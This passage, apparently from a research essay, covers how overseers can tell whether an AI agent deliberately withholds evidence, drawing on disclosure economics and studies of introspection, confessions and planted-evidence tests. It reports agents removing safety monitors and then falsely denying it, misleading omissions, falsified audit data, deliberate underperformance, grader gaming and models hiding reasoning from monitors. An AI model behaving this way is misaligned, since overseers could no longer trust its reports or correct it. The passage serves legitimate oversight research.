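At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, so it couldn't have found the answer by reading its own output. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept influenced the reply even though the model denied detecting it. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injections, just 2 of 50 replies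 suggested that it had noticed the concept.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with two large open models. Qwen3-235B detected up to 54% of injections, depending on the layer injected, but never correctly named more than 14%. Three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". They conclude that these models can detect that something is unusual without knowing what it is. Some of the detections may also be spurious. At one setting where detection worked well, injections led Qwen to claim 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

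Training can suppress accurate reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) removed the pattern of internal activity that drives refusals in Gemma 3 27B. The model's detection rate for injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%. The paper proposes that training teaches models to deny having thoughts, so they also deny real injections. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that signs of detection appear in a model's middle layers and weaken before it answers.

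The successes may not show introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which they left the model's internal activity alone but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had both passed the original kind of test, but they often labeled these trials as injections too. Even when they had the option of answering that someone had manipulated the prompt, they couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart. They may have detected only that something was odd.

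In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal activity of eight smaller open models and asked them whether anything had changed. They did no better than guessing. Yet probes detected the changes with 96% accuracy in one model and 75% in another, and a model trained to report them got all 200 test trials right. The information was present, but it didn't reach the models' answers without special training. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found much the same for an injected "pain" state. The state changed a model's behavior, but only one way of asking about it produced a higher rate of reports than in control runs, by 2.2 percentage points.

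Results also depend on where in the model researchers intervene. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal processing of one sentence out of nine and asked the model which one. Early in training, a probe found the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model was right only 11.1% of the time, which is chance level. The released model reached 89.6%, but only 37.7% when the researchers made the change a few layers later. So a single failure doesn't prove that a system can't report its internal states, and success may only mean that the information was easy to reach.

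### Reasoning that leaves out what changed the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, so the overseer can examine that reasoning too. Researchers test whether it mentions what actually changed an answer by adding hints to the question. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), for example, first records a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then asks again with a note that a Stanford professor prefers a different option. If the model switches to that option, the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the note.

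*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced an answer.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In both the reasoning and the final answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the final answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

A reader would have learned about the hint in a third of these cases from the final answers alone, and in 88% from the answers and reasoning together.

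The exact rates are uncertain. *Lie to Me* (2026) used two automated methods to judge whether models had acknowledged hints, and the overall rate was 69.7% under one and 82.6% under the other. The table relies on keywords, which can also match reasoning that mentions a hint in passing without being influenced by it.

A model that wrote about the hint in its reasoning could leave it out of its final answer simply because it stated only its conclusion. Final answers are usually much shorter than the reasoning and omit most of it, so the 55.4% doesn't establish concealment. Evidence of intent would require a comparison, such as whether models omit hints more often than equally important facts that don't make their answers look bad.

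In the 11.8% of cases with no mention anywhere, the model may have had nothing to report. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a shortcut in which the hint changes the answer but barely changes the written reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility of a subtle bias that builds up, mostly unstated, as the model reasons. Researchers know that the hint mattered from comparing the model's answers with and without it, but the model is given only one version of the question.

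A coding agent could be in the same position. Suppose a tight deadline leads it to skip the comparison of old and new refunds. In its reasoning, it might note only that the existing tests look sufficient, and it may have no way of knowing that it would have run the comparison given another day.

### Asking in three ways

A single answer can mislead in many ways, so an overseer should ask several kinds of questions about the same evidence and compare the answers. The overseer can start with a direct question, such as whether the agent found any problem with refunds.

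The next question should be less likely to trigger a denial. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, the correlation rose from 0.04 to 0.22 when models judged which of two situations was more likely to produce a behavior, instead of estimating a rate. In one evaluation, models denied everything when the question named any particular model but gave graded answers about AI agents in general. Asking for a confidence level may also help. One of Ferrara's models gave the same yes-or-no answer in every trial but was less confident when its internal activity had changed. But an indirect survey technique, in which the model says only how many behaviors on a list it would engage in, revealed nothing when Blandfort and Pawar tried it.

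The last question tests recognition. The overseer shows the agent several possible findings and asks which one it came across, so the agent doesn't have to search for the finding on its own.

The overseer should put each question to a fresh copy of the agent, restored from the saved session, because the recognition question reveals the answer to the others. The overseer also needs control copies, whose log shows matching refunds, to see how often an agent gives the "right" answer by guessing or by agreeing with a leading question.

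Suppose the list of mismatched refunds was in the agent's context when it filed its clean report. The overseer puts each of these questions to 20 copies and 20 controls:

- Did you find any problem with refunds? (5% of controls say yes.)
- In which of these five modules would a careful reviewer be most likely to find a defect? (20% of controls choose refunds.)
- Which of these four log lines did you see? (25% of controls choose the real line about a mismatch.)

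The table shows four possible results for the copies that did have the mismatches in their log.

| Direct question | Indirect question | Recognition | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 95% | The agent could report the mismatch but left it out |
| 10% | 80% | 90% | It can report the mismatch, but the direct question leads to a denial |
| 10% | 25% | 90% | It took in the log line but didn't connect it with a defect |
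| 5% | 20% | 25% | It can't report the mismatch, or it hides it consistently |

With 20 copies, five percentage points is one copy, so 25% on the indirect question is not meaningfully better than the controls' 20%.

The agent may have given the denials in the second row because training made it reluctant to admit faults, because it doesn't count a one-cent difference as a "problem", or because it is withholding information. In the third row, the agent clearly has the log line, but it had almost nothing to disclose about the defect because it hadn't recognized it.

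The overseer can roughly estimate q from these results by correcting for guesses. In the second row, the answers to the indirect question suggest that (0.80 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or 75%, of the copies can report the mismatch. The log was certainly in the agent's context, so q is about 0.25. If accuracy is evenly spread from 0 to 1 and the agent is strategic, the overseer should expect an accuracy of 0.33 when the agent is silent. An overseer who used only the direct question would put the share at about 5% and q at 0.95, and so would expect an accuracy of 0.49 and learn almost nothing from the clean report.

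The true q is probably above 0.25, because all three questions give the agent a hint it didn't have when it wrote its report. If so, its silence is somewhat weaker evidence of a defect than 0.33 suggests.

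## Telling deliberate withholding from failure to report

When an agent gives no sign of a refund problem under any kind of questioning, it may be unable to report the problem or may be consistently hiding it. More questions won't distinguish the two, because the answers look the same in both cases. Dye's model suggests testing whether the agent reports the problem when doing so won't lower its rating. A strategic sender withholds evidence to protect its rating, so it should disclose the evidence under those conditions, while a sender that can't report the evidence will stay silent either way.

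The content of the missing evidence is a weaker clue. Deliberate withholding removes bad news and leaves good news, but so does a tool that cuts off long error logs. An overseer therefore needs to vary how much the system stands to lose by disclosing evidence, as well as the content of that evidence.

### Changing what disclosure costs

Suppose the overseer has saved the coding agent's session just before it wrote its report, with the list of mismatched refunds in its working context. The overseer restores 100 copies and tells them that reporting a defect will not count against them. Another 100 copies learn that it will. The overseer then runs both versions again with a log in which every refund matches, and records how often the copies mention the refund comparison. Each explanation for silence predicts a different pattern:

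| Explanation | Bad result, no cost | Bad result, cost | Good result, no cost | Good result, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results go missing at random | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Bad results go missing more often | 50% | 50% | 85% | 85% |
| The warning about cost distracts the agent | 85% | 65% | 85% | 65% |
| The agent withholds bad results | 85% | 45% | 85% | 85% |

Real results will usually mix these patterns. Suppose that adding a penalty lowers reporting of the bad result from 85% to 45% and of the good result from 85% to 80%. The five-point drop for good results can't come from a wish to hide bad news, so the overseer assumes that about 80% of copies would have reported the bad result if none had withheld it. Only 45% did, so roughly 35/80, or 44%, of the copies that could have reported it chose not to. This estimates s, the share of informed senders who withhold when doing so benefits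 them.

The 35-point figure has a standard error of about 8 points with 100 copies in each of the four groups. With 20 copies in each, the standard error is about 18 points, and the same result could easily be due to chance.

The overseer can't learn much from a single run, because language models choose their words partly at random. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it trades and doesn't admit it, purely by chance and without any motive. Similarly, the two real models that Shkolnikov tested sometimes gave a false answer about an equipment log even when they rated the true answer as more likely.

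Asking the agent why it left something out doesn't help much either. Shkolnikov told the models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text and internal state by then, so no run could contain a choice of its own. When asked later, the models still named an option, which varied between runs, and gave an explanation that fit it. An agent could invent a reason for an omission in the same way. The models could keep a secret choice that was in their context, though, giving it about 99.9% of the probability.

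Dye's model also predicts that a strategic agent that would withhold bad evidence from an overseer who is unsure whether it exists will disclose it to one who knows it does. The overseer can test for this by telling some copies of the agent that the comparison appears in a log the overseer has seen, and telling others that the overseer has no record of it. Both messages have to mention the comparison. If only the first did, it might increase reporting simply by reminding a forgetful agent that it ran one.

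### What can spoil the test

The message "Reporting a defect will count against you" gives an agent a reason to withhold defects, but it might also make the agent think about them and so report more, which would hide some of the withholding. Runs with good results wouldn't reveal this effect, because they have no defects to recall. It helps to give all the copies the same sentence and vary only whether it says "will" or "will not".

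An agent might also treat the message as an instruction. If it learns that reporting a defect will cause trouble, it may conclude that the user doesn't want to hear about defects and omit them out of obedience. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that the goals in a prompt significantly affected how deceptively GPT-5 behaved. In some tests, the model gave auditors falsified measurements to avoid regulatory violations. Results like these show that a model will deceive in pursuit of a goal someone gives it, but not that it would deceive without being given one.

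The agent may also not believe the message. OpenAI describes cases in which a model correctly recognizes a safety test but wrongly concludes that the test rewards following every instruction. A model that misjudges rewards in this way may expect a penalty for reporting even after the overseer has removed it. The overseer should ask separate copies of the model what they expect to happen if they report a defect, and distrust any comparison in which they answer wrongly.

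Shkolnikov ran into several of these problems in the existing experiment closest to this test. Two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, played a trading agent that receives a secret tip about a merger and trades on it. The models then had to say whether they had received non-public information before the announcement. Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model preferred "No", the false answer, before the model wrote anything.

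In one comparison, the money at stake was neutral and the only change was whether the manager already knew about the tip. When the manager did not know, the preference for the false answer was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen. Simply misreading the instructions would not explain this difference, so it is good evidence that the chance to mislead someone affected the answer.

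The size of the effect depended heavily on wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively framed questions, but 8 and 1 with negatively framed ones. An overseer who tried only one phrasing could find a large effect or almost none.

Changing whether concealment was profitable gave a less clear result. Shkolnikov told the models to maximize quarterly returns and made concealment either protect the trading gains or forfeit them. A model pursuing profit should conceal more in the first case and less in the second. Under the positive framing, the instruction increased concealment in both cases, by 12 and 3 points for Gemma and by 9 and 4 for Qwen. But the models fell short of the standard on checks of whether they had understood the payoffs, so they may have misunderstood the incentive rather than ignored it. The experiment also tested lying rather than silence. A model that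 would lie to a manager would probably also stay silent, but a model that stays silent would not necessarily lie.

Identifying deliberate withholding also requires a baseline rate of ordinary mistakes. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) compared how often a model answered factual questions wrongly when it had a reason to lie and when it had none. In a small Llama model, disabling 12 of 1,024 attention heads, components that move information between words, reduced lying to about the level of ordinary mistakes. The model in that experiment had been told to lie, so the result concerns lying on request. The same comparison still works for omissions. If an agent omits 15% of bad results when it has no incentive to hide them, only omissions above that rate can be a response to an incentive.

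### Rewarding a separate confession

Developers can also try to remove the motive to withhold during training. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the main example. After a model gives its answer, a system message prompts it for a second output, called a confession. In it, the model lists every instruction the answer should have followed, judges whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult decisions. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty. The confession doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated can be rewarded for its answer and again for admitting that it cheated.

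OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behavior. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model broke instructions in half of all cases, it failed to confess 8.8% of its violations, and if it broke them in a tenth, it failed to confess 44%.

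One experiment deliberately used a weak grader that was bad at counting. The model had to write a letter with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. It learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after a sentence regardless of its real length, and the grader increasingly accepted the result. The same grader scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly every violation.

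*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model might cheat on its answer but not on its confession. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. The model can then expect more reward from the trick. A false confession might also have a 50% chance of fooling the grader, but an honest one may be accepted much more often because the model can easily show how it cheated. In that case the model can expect more reward for confessing honestly, even though the grader is just as easy to fool.

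OpenAI reports that almost all of the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't realized it had made a mistake. This matches the test's prediction that when a developer removes the motive to hide, withholding falls and the remaining failures are ones the sender couldn't report. The finding also suggests that better incentives would do little for an agent that doesn't recognize a one-cent refund error as a defect.

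Still, confessions are an imperfect version of the test. OpenAI notes that models admit to things in a confession that they hide in the main answer, but the two outputs differ in more than their rewards. The confession request also asks the model to go through its instructions one by one, which could lead it to report something it had left out unintentionally. A cleaner comparison would use the same request twice and tell the model in only one case that admissions will count against it.

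The grader is another weakness. It has no ground truth about whether the model followed its instructions, so it rewards an account that is plausible and backed by evidence. OpenAI's approach assumes that the truth is usually easier to support than a lie. Barak and colleagues add that checking one admitted fault is easier for a grader than searching an answer for every possible fault.

That asymmetry also makes a false clean report hard to catch. Suppose the grader accepts honest admissions 90% of the time. Hiding a fault then has a better chance of being accepted only if the grader would miss the fault more than 90% of the time. The grader would probably notice a crash, but it might well miss a few refunds that are off by a cent. Training could therefore teach a model to admit obvious faults and stay silent about subtle ones, which an overseer most needs help finding.

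OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept that used relatively little training. Barak and colleagues point out that grading without known answers lets developers add confessions to every kind of ordinary training task, so a model is less likely to learn to confess only in situations that look like safety tests.

### What later work on confessions found

The January 2026 follow-up by Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had behaved badly, training made it more likely to say that it had failed an objective and less likely to say it was unsure whether the behavior had occurred. This makes the confessions more useful to readers. But a model that became more thorough would improve in the same way as one that became more honest, so the change doesn't prove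 that the model had been hiding anything.

Results apparently got worse on one test, in which the model learns that it won't be deployed if it scores above 50% and so has a reason to fail on purpose. After training, most of the apparent misses were borderline cases in which the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid scoring above 50%. Confession training removes the penalty for admitting something, but it can't remove every other reason a model might have for keeping quiet. The model may have left out its reason for failing because that reason mattered for deployment, or because the confession form asks mainly whether it followed instructions.

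Barak and colleagues also warn that, in a confession, a model might answer questions honestly but not mention problems that nobody thought to ask about. A monitor is a model that looks for signs of particular behavior in another model's output. Confessions helped the monitor in some tests, but in many others it did worse with confessions than with the other model's written reasoning. Those other tests mostly measured whether a hint had influenced an answer, which a confession about broken rules isn't designed to reveal.

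*Split Personality Training* (2026) separates the reporter from the main model more completely. It trains an honest persona in an add-on set of weights that is switched off while the main model works, so training the persona can't change the main model's behavior. OpenAI's method trains one set of weights both to do the task and to report on it, so honesty training could in theory make the model worse at the task. The paper also describes earlier work in which models trained to admit simple factual mistakes became more willing to admit hidden objectives.

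A confession can also be false. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested 14 models with implanted quirks and found that confession rates varied greatly with the quirk and the question. A control model without an implanted quirk also gave a specific, sinister-sounding "confession", and the question largely determined its details. Confessions therefore also need to be compared with the answers of control copies.

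### Language models in disclosure games

Researchers have also had language models play games with explicit payoffs. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) introduces one called MixTalk, which falls between Grossman's apples example and a game where anyone can say anything. A sender knows 12 or 24 facts about, for example, a used car. It chooses which facts to state and may lie, but each statement slightly reduces its payoff. Half of the facts are checkable, but the receiver can make only a limited number of checks, and each one reduces its payoff. A sender caught lying is penalized.

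Mahmud and colleagues had five models play one another as job applicants and recruiters, medical claimants and insurers, and used-car sellers and buyers. They measured omission by weighting each missing fact by how much it mattered to the sender's payoff. In the smaller games, Grok 4.1 Fast left out facts carrying 8% of the total weight, compared with 52% for Gemini 3 Flash. In the larger games, the shares were 50% for Grok and 77% for Gemini.

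These figures alone don't show deliberate withholding, because an honest reporter with a tight budget can omit as much as a strategic one. Grok spent about the same amount on claims when the number of facts doubled, so it may have omitted many of them to save money. GPT-4.1-mini never lied, yet it left out about half of the important facts even in the smaller games.

Another experiment comes closer to Dye's model because it changes only the rules. Mahmud and colleagues paired Grok as sender with GPT-5-mini as receiver. When the receiver couldn't check anything and claims were free, Grok lied and exaggerated much more. When the receiver automatically learned the truth about every fact Grok stated, lying largely disappeared, and Grok instead revealed favorable facts and left out unfavorable ones. Disclosure theory predicts roughly this behavior from a sender that can't fake its evidence. The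 result suggests that an overseer who makes lies easy to catch, perhaps by requiring uneditable logs, should expect more omissions.

The receivers were less sophisticated. In the larger games, Kimi K2, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini gave missing facts almost exactly the average value they would have expected before reading the message, whereas theory predicts that a receiver will mark down facts the sender leaves out. If a receiver always treats silence as average, a strategic sender should hide everything below average, not only its worst evidence.

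In other games, models reveal too much. Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025) studied The Chameleon, a party game, in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* In games with four players, three know a secret word and the fourth, the chameleon, knows only a list of 16 words that contains it. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then everyone votes on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins if it escapes the vote or if it is caught but guesses the secret word. The informed players therefore have to show that they know the word without giving it away.

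When GPT-5 played every role, the informed players caught the chameleon in 64 of 100 games but lost all 100, because the chameleon guessed the word every time it was caught. They could have won 23% of games by giving uninformative clues and always voting for the first player. That vote has a one-in-four chance of catching the chameleon, which then has only a one-in-16 chance of guessing the word. In games between copies of GPT-4.1, the first informed player's clue alone let the chameleon guess the word about 85% of the time.

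Telling the models to be cryptic didn't help much. The caught chameleon's success rate fell from 86% to 68% in games between Llama models, but only from 71% to 68% between Qwen models. When Karabag and colleagues instead changed the models' internal activity to make their clues more secretive, the rate fell to 48% for Llama and 56% for Qwen. They suggest that the models have some ability to conceal information but misjudge how much others can work out from what they say.

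The models in these studies respond to incentives as Dye's sender does, but unlike that sender, they lie when lying is easy and sometimes reveal more than is in their interest. An overseer may therefore find clues in a report even when an agent is trying to hide something. But in The Chameleon, every player must say something about the secret, whereas a coding agent can leave refunds out of its report. The study also used models that are now more than a year old, and newer ones may be better at concealment.

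### Real cases and rival explanations

Outside these games, nobody states the payoffs, and the same behavior can have several explanations. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two incidents in which agents weakened its internal safety monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One agent, while moving a program to a new system, removed a monitor to match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

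The denial looks like concealment because the agent had carried out the removal itself, the admission would have been unwelcome, and the user had an interest in knowing. But the agent may instead have lost track of the removal, or described the finished work as it was supposed to be without checking what it had done. OpenAI suggested that the agents' behavior might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning they kept working on a task when they should have stopped, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

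Over-persistence is a better explanation for an agent removing a monitor than for the agent denying that it did so. Replaying the saved session could help show whether the denial is deliberate. If copies of the agent admit the removal when they expect no consequences and deny it when they expect someone to undo their work, they are probably hiding it. If they deny it equally often in both cases, confusion or a fixed habit is more likely.

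A case in *Trilemma* (2026) gives more direct evidence of motive. AI agents represented employees in a discussion about who should take on which task. Alice's agent posted that she had never done a staged rollout, a gradual release of new software, when she had done two. In its next step, the agent noticed that the statement was false but left it in place, and another participant later cited it as a reason not to give Alice the task.

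The agent later admitted that it hadn't corrected the error because doing so "could have reopened the staffing and put you back on T1", the task it had been trying to avoid. It clearly had the evidence and could state it. It told Alice, who stood to gain from the silence, but not the group, who would have acted on the information. The agent gave its reason afterward and may have invented it, but a memory failure wouldn't explain the omission, because the agent's reasoning shows that it noticed the mistake at once.

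### Habits and plans

An agent can report selectively without planning to, because graders rewarded reports that looked successful. The forum post *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* also distinguishes knowing what an action would lead to from giving that knowledge weight when acting. An agent might correctly explain, if asked, why nobody should remove a monitor, and still remove one after a long effort to get past an obstacle.

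A habit can also respond to incentives. Suppose graders punished admissions of failure mainly in tasks that mentioned a score. The agent might then learn to leave out failures whenever a prompt mentions a score, and so meet the test for withholding without predicting anyone's reaction. The test shows that an omission depends on the penalty for disclosure, but not how the agent came to behave that way. This may not matter much for interpreting silence, because what silence shows doesn't depend on motive.

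One of Shkolnikov's experiments suggests that incentives alone may not lead a model to work out how to conceal a source. Some versions of the trading game included an instruction to protect gains and a warning that reporting a non-public source would forfeit them. Other versions added an instruction to leave the source out and present the trade as the result of public analysis. This added instruction increased the preference for concealment by a further 48 percentage points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. It would have added little if the models had fully worked out the tactic from the incentive. Both are medium-sized open models, and stronger models may need less explicit instruction.

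Some models reason about the effects of their behavior, including effects on their own training. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found that GLM-5.3 occasionally considered that training might reinforce whatever it did, even though the test environments hadn't mentioned training. In some cases it reasoned that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. The model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but Højmark and Newman warn that a model could use the same reasoning to protect bad goals.

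The researchers didn't observe GLM-5.3 hiding evidence from an overseer, so the finding doesn't show that it withholds evidence. It does show that a model can have the kind of foresight that Dye's sender needs. The researchers' best guess is that this reasoning came from training, where the model learned to think at length about tests and rewards. If so, habits and plans are not entirely separate explanations, because training that rewards good-looking results can also teach a model to reason about what gets rewarded.

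Such a model could defeat the test in this section. It might report every defect when it thinks it is being trained or evaluated, then leave defects unreported in its ordinary work. Even a confession that can't lower its reward might seem harmful to it, because developers could read the confession and change how they train the next version. When an agent's reporting doesn't change with how much disclosure would harm it, the overseer should therefore also check whether the agent suspected a test.

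## Estimating the rates and updating on a silent report

Replaying a saved session can help explain one omission. An overseer who reads hundreds of clean reports also needs to know how often each kind of omission happens. Economists who study company managers have the same problem, but they have no sessions to replay. They can see which managers published an earnings forecast, but not which of the others withheld one.

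### How often managers withhold forecasts

Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic (2020), in *How often do managers withhold information?*, fitted a version of Dye's model to managers' annual earnings forecasts. They estimated that managers were unable to disclose 35% of the time and that informed managers withheld what they knew 17% of the time. Managers were therefore silent in 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.17, or 46%, of cases. The share of silent managers who had information was

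0.65 × 0.17 / (0.35 + 0.65 × 0.17) = 0.24

So about three quarters of the silent managers had nothing they could disclose.

Bertomeu, Liang and Marinovic (2022), in *A Primer on Structural Estimation in Accounting Research*, explain where such estimates come from. In the model, managers care about the share price but also have private reasons, which vary at random, to publish a forecast or withhold it. If they ignored the share price, their published forecasts would fall evenly on both sides of what investors expected. The more they care about it, the more the published forecasts lean toward good news, so researchers can use the size of that lean to infer how much managers care. Companies later publish their actual earnings whether or not the manager made a forecast, so researchers can see what followed each silence.

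In the model, a manager who has information this year will probably have it next year, so silence is more suspicious from someone who usually discloses. Marinovic (2020), in *Estimating Disclosure Models*, gives an illustration in which an informed manager has a 20% chance of having nothing in the next period, while an uninformed one has a 50% chance. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and managers care only about their current rating, then right after a disclosure q, the chance that the manager has no information, is 0.20, and a manager who stays silent is rated 0.31. That silence makes it more likely that the manager has lost access to information, so q rises to 0.33 and a second silence in a row is rated 0.37. Similarly, an overseer should worry more when a coding agent that has always attached its refund comparison leaves it out than when the agent has never attached one.

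Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic also estimate that investors' skepticism about silence reduces strategic withholding by a third. But such estimates depend heavily on the model. In *The dynamics of concealment*, Bertomeu, Marinovic and colleagues (2022) used the forecasts of US public companies to estimate a model in which managers build reputations. They found that managers had superior information about half the time and that firms concealed information about 40% of the time. That is more than twice the earlier estimate, whether the 40% refers to all periods or only to those in which managers had information.

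### Why the silence rate can't identify the cause

Suppose half of all senders are silent and quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1. Very different populations could produce that rate:

| Chance of having nothing (q) | Informed senders who withhold when it pays (s) | Value of silence | Disclosures with a value below 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 0.33 | 0% |
| 0.40 | 37.5% | 0.44 | 25% |
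| 0.50 | 0% | 0.50 | 33% |

The simplest method in Marinovic's slides assumes that every informed sender is strategic, as in the top row, and infers q from the silence rate. With a silence rate of 46% and normally distributed quality, the method gives a q of 0.24, which implies that 47% of silent managers are hiding something. The richer model estimated that share at 24%.

The last column shows how disclosed bad news helps estimate the rates. If all informed senders were strategic, none would disclose a value below 1/3. In the middle row, some do, but disclosures are 37.5% less common just below the threshold of 0.44 than just above it. This drop equals the share of informed senders who withhold values below the threshold.

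An overseer can find the value of silence without knowing q or s. The primer describes a method by Cheynel and Liu-Watts that relies on the fact that the average over all senders must combine those who disclosed and those who didn't:

value of silence = (overall average − share disclosing × their average) / share silent

In the top row, the overall average is 0.5 and the disclosing half averages 0.667, so the silent half averages (0.5 − 0.5 × 0.667) / 0.5 = 0.33. An overseer who eventually learns how well all the code worked can do the same calculation for a coding agent.

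The cause still matters when the overseer decides what to change. The overseer can't identify it from the scarcity of disclosed bad news alone, because a faulty tool can also produce that scarcity.

### Planting evidence

Unlike economists studying managers, an overseer of AI systems can decide what evidence the sender has. In a *planted-evidence test*, the overseer gives the system known evidence and records whether the system reports it. For the payment code, some trials would include a log of mismatched refunds and others a log in which every refund matches. The overseer can use these trials to estimate how often the system omits bad evidence and how often it omits good evidence, and needs both rates to interpret silence.

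Smyth and colleagues published a test of this kind using review tasks, though they planted only bad news. Before running any agents, they listed every file and line needed to identify each defect. They confirmed that a model given only the relevant files reported every defect, that it stopped reporting a defect once they removed it, and that every listed file was necessary. Without such checks, an overseer might count an agent as silent about a defect that no one could have found.

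Rates for one model don't apply to another. When its review was incomplete, Grok-4.6 left the gap unmentioned 65.9% of the time and falsely claimed a complete review 9.8% of the time. Claude Opus 5 never left the gap unmentioned, but falsely claimed a complete review 59.0% of the time. An overseer who applied Grok's rates to Claude would overestimate how often it leaves gaps unmentioned and underestimate how often it falsely claims a complete review.

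An agent's instructions also affect how often it discloses what it knows. *Trilemma* tested seven open models as agents representing employees. The agents knew personal facts, such as that their employee was unprepared for a task or preferred not to work with a certain colleague. Their instructions included one of three versions of a sentence about confidentiality, with 140 agents per version. The share of agents that disclosed a fact fell from 71% to 29% to 1% as the sentence became stricter. The low figure isn't a failing, since an agent might rightly keep such private matters to itself, but the drop shows why a test should use the same instructions as the real work.

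The agent also needs somewhere to put its report. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) gave models tasks whose instructions conflicted with a user's stored preference. In 887 runs, the model resolved the conflict by calling a tool, and in 98.8% of these the response contained only the tool call, which left no room for an explanation. These models belong with the senders who have nothing they can disclose, and a test that ignored the format would misclassify them as withholders.

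A judge scoring a vague report may give it credit for a fact it only hints at. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026), which studies what service agents tell their users, counts a type of information as disclosed only if the judge can point to the exact words that convey it. An overseer could adopt the same rule, so that "some checks need follow-up" would not count as reporting a refund mismatch.

The number of trials determines how precisely the overseer can estimate the rates. If an agent omits 2 of 20 planted defects, the 95% confidence interval for its omission rate runs from 3% to 30%. If it omits 10 of 100, the interval runs from 6% to 17%. If an agent reports 90% of good results and 80% of bad ones, the overseer needs about 200 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running the same defect 200 times mostly measures how the agent handles that defect, so the overseer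 should plant many different ones. Smyth and colleagues acknowledge that their 1,140 runs cover only five scenarios.

### When the agent suspects a test

All these rates come from trials, and an agent that recognizes a trial may behave differently in it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

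If that rate held in a planted-evidence test with 200 trials, the model would treat only about 8 of them as ordinary work. Even if the model reported the evidence in all 8, the overseer couldn't rule out an omission rate of up to 31% when the model doesn't suspect a test. Those 8 trials might also differ from the rest in other ways.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. Anthropic, which makes Claude, examined the model's internal activity in its own audits and found that the suspicion of being tested influenced a choice in 43% of transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. An overseer needs to know both to correct the rates from a test.

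Reading the agent's reasoning for signs of suspicion is a natural check, but it is becoming less reliable. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技 on AISI's findings, says that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to. They still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models do it unprompted. In the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

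In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. In the incident they studied, Claude Mythos 5 had often reasoned that its targets were simulated when they were real people. So an overseer should believe the result if an agent withholds planted defects, but should allow for worse behavior in ordinary work if the agent reports them all.

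It helps if the trials resemble the agent's actual work. Smyth and colleagues used neutral prompts and each company's own agent software where it had one, and they did not question the agents afterward. An overseer could also use real defects that engineers found only after an agent had filed a clean report. The agent can't recognize these as a test because nobody planted them, but they reveal only the omissions that someone eventually noticed.

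### Updating on the coding agent's report

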